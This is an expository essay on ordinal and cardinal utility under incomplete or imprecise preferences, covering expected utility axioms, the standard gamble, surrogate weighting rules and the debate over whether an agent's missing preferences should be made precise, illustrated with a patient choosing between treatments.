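# Ordinal and Cardinal Utility When Preferences Are Incomplete or Imprecise

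## What comparisons fix and what they leave open

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Ordinal utility represents only the order of the outcomes, while cardinal utility also represents how far apart they are. These distances matter when the agent must choose between a certain but middling outcome and a chance of a better one. The textbook theory of both kinds assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, but many real agents cannot. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for at least one pair of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. They are imprecise if they determine a value only to within a range, because the agent has not settled the matter or because nobody has found out. Decision theorists disagree about what such an agent, or a doctor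 or trustee acting for the agent, should do about the missing information.

Nineteenth-century economists mostly took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that social scientists should rely on comparisons of better and worse instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits that argument with replacing pleasure with preference as the basic notion of the social sciences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reintroduced numbers with meaningful distances between them, which they derived from preferences among gambles.

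### Preference, indifference and neither

A ≽ B means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the other relations in terms of this one. The agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. The standard theory's completeness axiom requires at least one of the two to hold for every pair of options, which excludes the case where neither does.

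In conversation people often run indifference and the absence of any ranking together. Mandler, in *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters*, imagines Jamie and Pat picking a film. Jamie claims to be indifferent and asks Pat to choose, and Pat replies in kind. Mandler doubts them both. On the usual textbook assumptions about bundles of goods, the bundles exactly as good as a given one form a thin curve, so indifference ought to be a fluke, and yet people who cannot say which option they prefer are everywhere. His explanation is that they are unable to rank the options. (The argument about thin curves suits quantities of goods better than it suits films, but the distinction does not depend on it.)

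A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If Jamie likes coffee and was indifferent between two films, adding a free coffee to one will make Jamie prefer it. If Jamie could not compare the films, Jamie may well still be unable to compare them after the coffee is added.

Whether preferences can be incomplete depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, as on the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, preferences are always complete, because the agent will end up choosing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, a person can choose without having made the judgement, so their preferences can be incomplete.

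### Order and distance

A function u represents an agent's preferences ordinally if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B (A is at least as good as B for the agent). For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive (transitive meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). Any strictly increasing transformation of u represents the same preferences, because it preserves the order of the options and u represents only that order.

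When an agent's preferences are incomplete, one can still find a function that gives A a higher number than B whenever she prefers A to B. But a higher number for A does not always mean that she prefers A. Any single function of this kind also assigns numbers to options she never ranked against each other, and those numbers imply a ranking or a tie between them.

Cardinal utility allows far fewer changes than ordinal utility. A function u can be replaced only by u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has the same form. It changes the zero point and the size of a degree, but if one temperature difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

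A patient ranks cure above partial relief and partial relief above no relief. She can choose between option S, which gives partial relief for certain, and option G, which gives a 40% chance of cure and otherwise no relief. The table shows the expected utility of each option under three utility functions. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

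| | Function A | Function B | Function C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Partial relief | 0.35 | 0.55 | 24 |
| Cure | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Expected utility of S | 0.35 | 0.55 | 24 |
| Expected utility of G | 0.40 | 0.40 | 26 |
| Higher | G | S | G |

All three functions rank the outcomes in the same order, so they are interchangeable as ordinal utilities, but A and B rank the treatments S and G differently. C is A multiplied by 40 with 10 added, so it ranks all gambles the same way A does. Partial relief lies 35% of the way from no relief to cure on both A and C, and 55% of the way on B. The choice between S and G depends on this percentage, which her ranking of the three outcomes does not determine.

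Even a full cardinal function does not set an absolute level of utility or justify comparing utility between people. Two patients could both have function A even though one regards a cure as life-changing and the other as a mild convenience.

### How a gamble yields a number

Multiplying utilities by probabilities goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. As HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes, von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the formula, and their main contribution was to ground it in conditions on preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. There are four conditions:

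- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with any third lottery N is at least as good as the same mixture with M in L's place.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

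An agent who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility on some function u, and any other function that does this is a positive linear transformation of u. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known and that the agent does not care about the randomising device itself.

People have disputed each of the conditions. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay that defends the theory, discusses a difficult case for each of the last two, continuity and independence. Continuity implies that someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some tiny chance of immortality to get the green pair. Without continuity, an agent can have two utility functions, one for grave matters and one for trifles, and use the second only to break ties on the first. The essay argues that such an agent will behave almost exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser,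 because exact ties on grave matters hardly ever occur. The case for independence involves a parent who is indifferent between her son and her daughter getting a free car, but would rather toss a coin for it. Independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either gift. One could redescribe the outcomes so that "getting the car by a fair toss" differs from "getting the car", but then the parent cares about the randomising device, which the theorem assumes she does not.

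The axioms suggest a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. We assign no relief a utility of 0 and a cure a utility of 1, then ask the patient to compare partial relief with a gamble that cures her with probability p and otherwise does nothing. She prefers partial relief when p is close to 0 and the gamble when p is close to 1, so by continuity she is indifferent at some value in between. At that value, the gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so partial relief also has utility p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same procedure to holidays. If someone likes Amsterdam least and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

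Independence then lets us apply the patient's indifference point to other choices. Suppose it is 0.45, and a third treatment offers a 20% chance of cure, a 50% chance of partial relief and a 30% chance of nothing. Independence lets her replace the partial relief with its equivalent, a 45% chance of cure, and stay exactly as well off. The treatment is then equivalent to a 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 42.5% chance of cure and otherwise nothing, which is better than option G's 40%. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of cure, which is its expected utility.

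All of this requires the patient to have an indifference point, and the proof relies on completeness to show that there is one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern openly made this assumption, asking the reader to accept "for the moment" an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete" (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*).

### The patient who cannot name the point

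Suppose the patient can answer only some of the procedure's questions. She prefers partial relief to a 30% chance of cure, and a 60% chance of cure to partial relief, but she has no settled preference between partial relief and a 35%, 45% or 55% chance of cure.

Her preferences have a gap across that range, rather than indifference. If she were indifferent between partial relief and a 40% chance of cure, then by transitivity she would prefer a 45% chance of cure to partial relief, since she surely prefers a 45% chance to a 40% chance. But she has no such preference, and the same reasoning works at any other point in the range.

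Her answers still settle many comparisons. A utility function is compatible if it agrees with every comparison she has given. If no relief has utility 0 and a cure has utility 1, the compatible functions are those that give partial relief a utility between 0.3 and 0.6. All of them rank a treatment with a 70% chance of cure above S. They also agree on some choices she hasn't been asked about. For example, a treatment with a 50% chance of partial relief and otherwise no relief has a utility between 0.15 and 0.30, so it ranks below G, which has a utility of 0.40 on every compatible function.

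G ranks above S if partial relief is worth less than 0.4, and below S if it is worth more. Functions A and B in the table are both compatible with everything the patient has said. S and G are therefore unranked, meaning that some compatible functions rank S higher and others rank G higher.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

We could try to close the gap by asking her, without using gambles, how big an improvement partial relief would be compared with the further step from partial relief to cure. Her answer would also produce cardinal numbers, but they need not match the ones derived from gambles.

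Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, illustrate this second kind of measurement with a young doctor who scores five cities as places to live: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The scores give her ranking of the cities, and the differences between them give her strength of preference, without any reference to gambles. Moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves the order of the cities, but only positive linear ones also preserve the order of the improvements.

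An example in *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) shows why the two kinds of number can differ. Suppose you are indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin toss for eight oranges or none. The toss yields four oranges on average, so by the conventional definition you are risk averse. But suppose also that going from no oranges to three is exactly as big an improvement for you as going from three to eight. Then three oranges lie halfway up your scale of value from none to eight, and the coin toss averages out to the same halfway point. Your indifference follows entirely from the declining value of extra oranges, not from an aversion to risk itself. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

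Their formal version compares a utility function u, derived from choices among gambles, with a value function v, derived from strength of preference, both over amounts x of some good. The usual measure of risk aversion, r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), measures how sharply u bends. The same expression for v, m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), measures how quickly extra units lose their value. A person is relatively risk averse where r is greater than m, because her choices among gambles are then more cautious than the declining value of extra units can explain. The usual measure and theirs can classify the same person differently. For example, someone with v(x) = √x who judges gambles by their average payoff, so that u(x) = x, is risk neutral on the usual measure and relatively risk prone on theirs.

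The difference can change which treatment a patient chooses. One patient might feel that partial relief takes her 60% of the way to a cure but like taking risks, so that her utility is the square of her value. Her standard-gamble number is then 0.36, and she picks G. Another might feel that it takes her only 35% of the way but be cautious, so that her utility is the square root of her value, about 0.59. She picks S. A doctor who asked only about the size of the improvement would predict both choices wrongly.

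Not everyone accepts that strength of preference means anything. Smith and Dyer report that the economist Mark Machina said he would ask what the question meant if somebody asked him to compare the strengths of two preferences. No choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to the answer. Dyer and Sarin find a difficulty with each way of giving strength of preference a meaning. Measuring it by willingness to pay brings in money as a second good, and works only if the value of money does not depend on which outcome one has. Introspection cannot be checked against behaviour. Defining strength by choices among even-chance lotteries makes u and v coincide by definition. John Harsanyi thought they should coincide, but Daniel Ellsberg, Peter Fishburn and others rejected the idea because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk.

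In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Dyer and Sarin later worked out when one can read the risky function as a measure of strength of preference. The key condition is that the agent's preference differences between acts in one state of the world do not depend on what the acts would bring in other states. That may be reasonable, but Dyer and Sarin point out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not imply it. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) reach a similar position from within expected utility theory. They argue that a person's attitude to risk depends on both the marginal utility of money and an independent attitude to "pure risk".

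Experiments have given mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* measured both functions for the same subjects, in a decision that did not involve money, and found that value and utility "were not equivalent constructs"; an s-shaped curve gave the best conversion from one to the other. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) derived the utility of money from risky choices and compared it with introspective judgements of strength. The two measures agreed well when they analysed the choices with prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Part of the mismatch found in other studies may therefore come from applying expected utility to people who do not follow it. Some of it may also come from inferring more than a ranking from riskless choices. Wakker (2022), in *Transforming Ordinal Riskless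 Utility into Cardinal Risky Utility*, revisited an experiment that had found consumers' choices among bundles of goods inconsistent with their choices under risk, and showed that a single function fits both if the riskless numbers are used only to rank the bundles.

The patient's range of 0.3 to 0.6 came from gambles, so it reflects how she feels about risk as well as how much she wants relief. Her hesitation could come from either. She may know quite well how much partial relief would improve her life and still be unsure how much risk to take for a cure.

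### Is the number missing or only unknown?

The patient's answers don't show why they stop at 30% and 60%. She may have a definite indifference point, say 45%, that nobody has found, perhaps because the clinic asked only two questions or because she needs more time to think. In that case, S is the better treatment by her own preferences, and the gap reflects missing information. Or there may be no such point for her to discover, however long she reflects. Mandler writes that even when people are well informed and the alternatives are clear, there may be "no bedrock of true preference that lies below".

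The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences divides gaps more finely, into three kinds. Some have exactly one resolution, which observation or introspection can discover. Others have several, and it is undetermined which one the agent would reach. The rest have none, and the entry's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

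Formal models also differ in whether a gap lies in the agent's preferences or in what we know about them, as Cailloux and Destercke show with two models that score options on three criteria. The first counts x as at least as good as y if x does at least as well on two of the criteria and does not trail by two points or more on any. Suppose x scores (0, 0, 2) and y scores (1, 1, 0). x does at least as well on only one criterion, while y does so on two but trails by two points on the third. Neither is at least as good as the other, and since no information is missing, the gap is in the preferences themselves. The second model starts from the known fact that the agent prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0) and assumes that a criterion on which two options score equally makes no difference. This implies that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not how she would compare (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). She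 may still have a firm view about that comparison, which we could learn by asking her.

The right response to a blank on the form can therefore depend on whether the patient's number exists. If it does, a doctor can look for it, or estimate it and risk being wrong. If it does not, no estimate can be right or wrong, and pressing her for an answer may create a preference she did not have.

Decision theorists have proposed three main ways of dealing with a patient like this one. First, she, or someone for her, can settle on one number and maximise expected utility with it. At the midpoint of her range, partial relief is worth 0.45, and she should take S. Second, she can keep her answers as constraints and act only on comparisons that all the compatible utility functions agree on. Neither treatment then beats the other, and she may take either if these are the only two on offer. Third, she can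 use one number but ignore differences in expected utility below a set margin. S leads G by 0.05 at the midpoint, so with a margin of 0.1 she has no reason to prefer S.

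## The case for settling on precise numbers

The patient has to choose a treatment or leave the clinic with none, which is also a choice. With a single utility function, she can always decide by comparing two expected utilities and taking the option with the larger one, or either option if they are equal. If she uses the same function for later choices over the same outcomes, those choices will be consistent too. If she values partial relief at 0.45, she won't pay to swap S for G on Tuesday and pay again to swap back on Thursday. Some decision theorists go further and argue that agents with incomplete preferences are open to sure losses. A precise number also makes the reasoning easy to check. S beats G as long as partial relief is worth more than 0.40, so anyone who disagrees with the choice knows what to dispute.

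Someone who settles on a precise number still needs a way to choose it. She could average over the values it might have, derive it from a ranking, or complete her preferences by a rule.

### Averaging over the possible values

Suppose the patient has a definite indifference point between 0.3 and 0.6, but nobody knows where it is. Her doctor can then treat it like any other unknown quantity. Let u be the utility of partial relief, and suppose the doctor thinks every value in the range is equally likely. The expected utility of S is the average of u, which is 0.45. The expected utility of G is 0.40 whatever u is, so S is better by 0.05. Only the average of u matters, because the expected utility of any treatment is linear in u. For example, a 50% chance of partial relief has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

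The uniform belief is an assumption, though, and a doctor who suspected that the patient was near the bottom of her range might arrive at an average of 0.38 and recommend G. Having no information about u doesn't determine which belief to hold either, because the doctor could equally well describe the unknown as a ratio, the improvement from no relief to partial relief divided by the improvement from partial relief to cure. That ratio lies between 3/7 and 3/2, and a uniform belief about it gives u an average of about 0.48. S is better than G on either uniform belief, but a gamble with a 46% chance of cure would be better than S on the first and worse on the second.

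Another problem arises even if everyone agrees on the belief about u. When we average over several utility functions, the result depends on which two outcomes we use to fix the scale. It shouldn't, because the zero point and unit of a cardinal utility function are arbitrary. The table compares S with a 44% chance of cure, using the same uniform belief about u between 0.3 and 0.6 throughout.

| Outcomes that fix the scale | S | 44% chance of cure | Chance of cure that ties with S |
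|---|---|---|---|
| No relief 0, cure 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 45.0% |
| No relief 0, partial relief 1 | 1 | 1.017 | 43.3% |
| Partial relief 0, cure 1 | 0 | −0.045 | 46.4% |

On the second scale, a cure is worth 1/u. The average of 1/u over the range is ln 2 / 0.3, or about 2.31, and 44% of that is 1.017. So the gamble wins on this scale, although it loses on the other two.

For any single value of u, all three scales rank the treatments identically. But averaging combines the treatments' leads at different values of u, and the size of those leads depends on the scale. If u is 0.3, the gamble leads S by 0.14 on the first scale and by 0.47 on the second. If u is 0.6, S leads by 0.16 on the first and 0.27 on the second. Moving to the second scale therefore increases the gamble's lead by a larger factor than S's. The same problem arises in comparing utility between two people. Each value of u describes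 a patient she might turn out to be, and preferences among gambles don't determine which of these possible patients has more at stake.

A defender of averaging can reply that the patient's situation sometimes determines which scale is right. If she was healthy until last year, she may know how much better a cure would be than her present state and be unsure only about partial relief. The step from no relief to cure is then the same size whatever the value of u, which supports the first scale. If she has had partial relief before and cannot imagine being cured, the second scale looks better. But this reply relies on judgements about the size of improvements, and not everyone accepts that such judgements mean anything apart from choices, as the previous section explained.

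Another reply is to adopt a convention, such as always giving the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. This produces a definite answer and matches the standard gamble, but the answer can still depend on which outcomes are listed. If one treatment carries a risk of death, death becomes the new zero, and the comparison between S and the gamble can change if the doctor's uncertainty about how bad no relief is is correlated with the uncertainty about partial relief.

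One can also reply that the choice of scale makes little difference. With the patient's range, the three scales give different rankings only for gambles with a chance of cure between 43.3% and 46.4%, and G, at 40%, ranks below S on all three scales. The choice matters more for a patient whose range is wide. If u could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a gamble would need a 36%, 50% or 64% chance of cure to equal S, depending on the scale.

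### Numbers from a ranking

Decision analysts often have only a ranking to work with, not even a range. Suppose a patient is comparing drugs on pain relief, side effects and convenience, and each drug has a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The usual additive model gives a drug the overall value w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where the v's are its scores and the w's are weights that add up to 1. Each weight measures how much it matters to go from 0 to 1 on its criterion. The patient can rank the weights, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, but cannot put numbers on them.

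The weights that agree with her ranking form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Rank-order centroid weights, or ROC weights, are the centre of this triangle, which is the average of its corners:

- w₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.611
- w₂ = (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.278
- w₃ = (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.111

With n criteria, the weight of the criterion ranked i-th is (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n). The centre is also the average of all the points in the triangle if every point is equally likely, so using ROC weights amounts to applying the previous method's uniform belief to the weights. Suppose drug X scores 1 on pain relief and 0 on the other two criteria, while drug Y scores 0.2 on pain relief and 1 on the others. With ROC weights, X scores 0.611 overall and Y scores 0.511.

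Barron and Barrett introduced the standard test of such weights in 1996. A computer draws "true" weights and scores at random and finds the best option. It then discards everything about the weights except their order, applies a formula such as ROC, and checks whether the formula picks the same option. The hit rate is the share of trials in which it does, and the value loss is how much worse the formula's pick is than the best option. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, they compared three formulae and found all of them "surprisingly efficacious", with ROC the most accurate.

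Later simulations support this. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, generated 5,000 random problems of each size and compared ROC weights with several other rules, including worst-case ones. In their companion paper, *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (2009), ROC weights picked the best option in 79% to 88% of cases, for problems with 5 to 15 criteria and a similar number of options. Keeping the top two options retained the best one in about 90% of cases.

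The companion paper also simulated decision makers who could only rank the weights and the options on each criterion. Averaging over all the values consistent with such a ranking spaces the options equally. The hit rate fell to 71–76%. The average value loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03–0.08, but the worst single losses ranged from 0.19 to 0.54 depending on the size of the problem. Accuracy recovered much of the way when decision makers also ranked the gaps in value between neighbouring options. With known weights, this extra ranking raised the hit rate from 77–81% to 91–93%.

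The treatment example shows why a ranking of gaps helps so much. If the patient had only ranked her three outcomes, equal spacing would put partial relief at 0.5, and S would beat G. If she added that the step from no relief to partial relief was smaller than the step from partial relief to cure, u would have to be below 0.5. The average of its possible values would then drop to 0.25, and G would beat S.

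How well ROC performs also depends on how the computer draws the true weights. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, distinguish two models of a decision maker. In the first, she divides a fixed budget of, say, 100 points among the criteria. In the second, she gives each criterion as many points as she likes, and the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1. ROC fits only the first model. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, averaged a million random draws from each. For three criteria, the first model gave average weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, in line with ROC, and the second gave 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15. With the second set of weights, drug Y beats drug X by about 0.57 to 0.52, although the patient's ranking of the criteria is the same.

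In Lakmayer and Danielson's simulations with three criteria and three options, ROC picked the best option 90% of the time under the first model and 87% under the second. With twelve of each, the rates were 83% and 74%. The accuracy of a rival formula, sum reciprocal, which makes the i-th weight proportional to 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n, varied much less. With nine criteria it stayed between 81% and 83%, while ROC's ranged from 84% down to 76%.

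Simulations alone can't establish which model is closer to how real people weight criteria. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulae with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in real decisions. Sum reciprocal came closest on average, and ROC did relatively poorly. For three criteria, sum reciprocal gives 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, which again favours drug Y. Real weights may therefore be more even than ROC assumes. However, elicited weights are an imperfect standard because the way an analyst asks the questions affects the weights people give, as Sarabando and Dias note.

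This is a respectable case for using a formula if someone has a true set of weights but little time. The formula will usually find the best option, and when it doesn't, the loss will often be small. But all the hit rates assume that a true set of weights exists. Danielson and Ekenberg concede that the real weights may be "unknown or even inexistent", and if they don't exist, a hit rate measures nothing about the decision maker.

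### Completing the preferences by a rule

A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference and indifference the agent has given and ranks the remaining pairs. Incomplete preferences usually have a great many completions. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, propose picking the complete ranking whose choices differ least from those of the original preferences. They don't assume that the agent has a hidden ranking that the rule should recover.

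Nishimura and Ok compare a complete ranking with the original preferences on every menu, meaning every set of options the agent might face. The original preferences allow an option if the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. A complete ranking allows only the highest-ranked options on the menu. For each menu, Nishimura and Ok count the options that one allows and the other does not, and then they add up the counts across menus. The ranking with the smallest total is the best complete approximation.

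This measure gives more weight to differences near the top of a ranking. In one of their examples, an agent ranks five options from best to worst. Swapping the bottom two changes her choice only in the menu that contains just those two, while swapping the top two changes it in eight menus. An older measure, which counts the pairs that two rankings order differently, treats the swaps as equally large.

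Nishimura and Ok prove that the best approximation is always a completion, so the rule never overrides a preference the agent has stated. Since a completion can only narrow what the agent may choose, the best one leaves as many options as possible open to her, counted over all menus. In several cases the result is a familiar ranking. If an agent scores options on two criteria and prefers one option to another only when it does at least as well on both and better on one, the best approximation ranks options by the sum of their two scores. If she can't compare any of the options, the best approximation makes her indifferent between all of them.

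When S and G are the only options, the rule makes the patient indifferent between them, whereas averaging recommended S. A third option can change this result. Suppose the hospital also offers S⁺, which is S with a small fee waived, and that she prefers S⁺ to S but still cannot rank either against G. Checking the four menus with more than one option shows that the best completion ties S⁺ with G and places both above S. The only difference from her original preferences is that she must now take G when offered just S and G. If the hospital instead offers a slightly improved version of G, the same reasoning places S above G.

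The patient's view of S and G is the same in all three cases, so the rule's result depends on which other treatments are on the list. That may not matter for some of the uses Nishimura and Ok have in mind, such as sharpening predictions about indecisive people or measuring how indecisive they are. But the rule is hard to defend as advice to the patient, because an offer to waive a fee for S is no reason to choose G over S with the fee.

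### Having to become precise and being precise

The three methods can give different numbers or rankings, and each leaves some decision to whoever applies it. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that we should expect this, even if agents ought to have precise preferences.

She criticises a programme in welfare economics known as preference purification. Economists have traditionally measured people's welfare by their preferences, so as not to impose their own idea of what is good for people. But people's choices are often inconsistent. Purifiers therefore work out what consistent preferences a person would have without her mistakes, and measure her welfare by those. One defence of the method is that people ought to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so preferences that satisfy them must show what is really good for a person by her own standards.

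Thoma grants that people ought to satisfy the axioms, and finds the sure-loss arguments the most persuasive reason to think so. She describes people whose underlying attitudes are too vague or unsettled to produce a unique set of preferences. A row of flats, for example, might run from tacky to tasteful, each differing from the next by something as small as a door handle. A tenant who cares only about whether a flat is tasteful is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats, yet she prefers the last flat to the first. Transitivity requires her to prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, but her taste doesn't determine where.

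The same can happen with trade-offs, as when a tenant has no exact view of how much extra space would make up for a longer commute. It can also happen with risk. Thoma uses a version of the Allais paradox in which people first choose between €250 million for certain and a lottery that pays €1.25 billion 10% of the time, nothing 1% of the time and €250 million otherwise. They then choose between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people choose the certain money first and then the chance of the larger prize, which violates the independence axiom. They could become consistent by choosing more cautiously in the second case or more boldly in the first. Thoma hypothesizes that often no psychological fact about them determines which change better fits their attitude to risk.

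Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Rationality requires such a person to adopt precise preferences.
2. Several sets of precise preferences would satisfy that requirement, and neither the axioms nor her existing attitudes favour one of them.
3. Until she adopts one, nobody has grounds for attributing any particular one to her.
4. If her welfare depends on her own attitudes, it can therefore remain indeterminate within some range.

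The fallacy is to infer from the first step that her welfare already has a precise measure. Similarly, a rule that everyone must pick a side of the road to drive on doesn't imply that one side was correct before anyone picked.

A purifier can resist the third step by claiming that a consistent set of preferences already exists inside the person, hidden by bias and confusion. Thoma accepts that anyone with independent grounds for this belief does not commit the fallacy. She finds the belief implausible, since it implies that a tenant who wavers between two flats acts against her better judgement on at least some days. She adds that some people commit the same fallacy by inferring the hidden preferences from the requirement of consistency itself.

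An economist who makes this error, deciding that one flat is the tenant's true preference, may try to steer her towards it, although neither choice went against her interests. Thoma suspects that economists choose this supposed true preference according to their own values. Her examples are the assumption in work on nudging that people really prefer the healthier snack, and methods for correcting risky choices that in effect impose risk neutrality. She sees two honest alternatives. Economists can use a framework that allows indeterminate rankings, such as Bernheim and Rangel's, which sets aside clear mistakes and then ranks one option above another only where a person's choices agree across contexts. Or they can settle the ranking by objective values such as health, provided they admit that they are no longer measuring welfare purely by the person's own attitudes.

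If the patient has no indifference point, Thoma's argument rules out treating 0.45 as a measurement of her welfare. A clinic could not claim that S makes her better off than G by 0.05, or that taking G would be a mistake. Averaging would also lose its original justification, because the doctor would have no unknown number to form beliefs about.

The patient may still settle on a number to act. Thoma herself says that one way to meet the requirement of precision is to form preferences for the purpose of choice, arbitrarily if necessary. She adds that someone who does this may still have vague desires, and then her welfare can stay indeterminate even if her choices are consistent. The patient can adopt 0.45 and take S, or adopt 0.35 and take G. Either number will keep her later choices consistent if she sticks to it, so the need for consistency gives her a reason to have a number but no reason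 to prefer 0.45 to 0.35. A doctor who enters 0.45 on her behalf is making part of the decision for her and should tell her so.

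## The case for keeping comparisons as constraints

A doctor can keep the patient's answers as constraints and consider every utility function compatible with them, rather than picking 0.45 or 0.35 on the patient's behalf. On this view, option x is at least as good as option y exactly when x's expected utility is at least as high as y's on every compatible function. If x's expected utility is also higher on at least one of them, x is better than y.

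This rule avoids three problems from the previous section. It doesn't require any belief about where in the range the patient's value lies. It doesn't depend on which two outcomes fix the scale, because it compares the treatments on one function at a time. And adding a third treatment to the list can't change how S compares with G, although it could under Nishimura and Ok's rule.

The doctor also doesn't need to know whether the patient has an unknown indifference point or none at all. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give both possibilities as reasons to allow incomplete preferences. If the patient has an unknown indifference point, a treatment that scores higher on every compatible utility function is better for her wherever that point lies. If she has none, the treatment is still better according to all the preferences she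 has.

### What a single function can record

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, made the first systematic attempt to do without the axiom. He thought all the axioms of utility theory described real people badly, but only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose.

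Aumann kept a single utility function but asked less of it. He showed that if there are finitely many outcomes, and the agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a weak continuity condition, then there is a function u with two properties:

- If the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, the expected utility of p is higher.
- If the agent is indifferent between p and q, their expected utilities are equal.

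The continuity condition excludes an agent who prefers z to y but prefers any mixture of x and y to z as long as the mixture contains some x, however little.

Any function that assigns partial relief a value strictly between 0.3 and 0.6 has both properties for the patient. Such a function is useful, as Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, because maximising it over the available treatments always selects an undominated option. This means the patient prefers no other available option to the one selected. If she did, the function would assign that other option a higher number.

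However, a single function can't show where her preferences have gaps. If the function assigns partial relief a utility of 0.45, S has a higher expected utility than both G and a 25% chance of cure, although she prefers S only to the 25% chance.

Aumann published a correction under the same title in 1964 because another theorem in the paper was false as stated. That theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity condition. The result about a single function is separate from it.

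### A set of functions that records the gaps too

To record the gaps as well, we need more than one function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which circulated as a working paper in 2001 and appeared in a journal in 2004, worked out when a set of functions captures an agent's preferences exactly. Their conditions are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

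- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity and independence, as before.
- Continuity: suppose the lotteries p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on approach p, while q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on approach q. If each pₙ is at least as good as the corresponding qₙ, then p is at least as good as q.

Reflexivity replaces completeness. The continuity condition also had to change, because the version given earlier requires some mixture of cure and no relief to be exactly as good as partial relief, and no such mixture exists for this patient. The new version only prevents a preference from vanishing at the limit.

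The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that p is at least as good as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in U. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Danan and colleagues note that Shapley and Baucells had also proved a version of the theorem in 1998.

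One direction is easy to check. Ranking options by the expected value of a single utility function satisfies all the conditions, and they still hold when several functions must agree. For example, if L has at least as high an expected utility as M under every function, and M has at least as high as N, then L has at least as high as N under every function. Only completeness can fail, because the functions may disagree.

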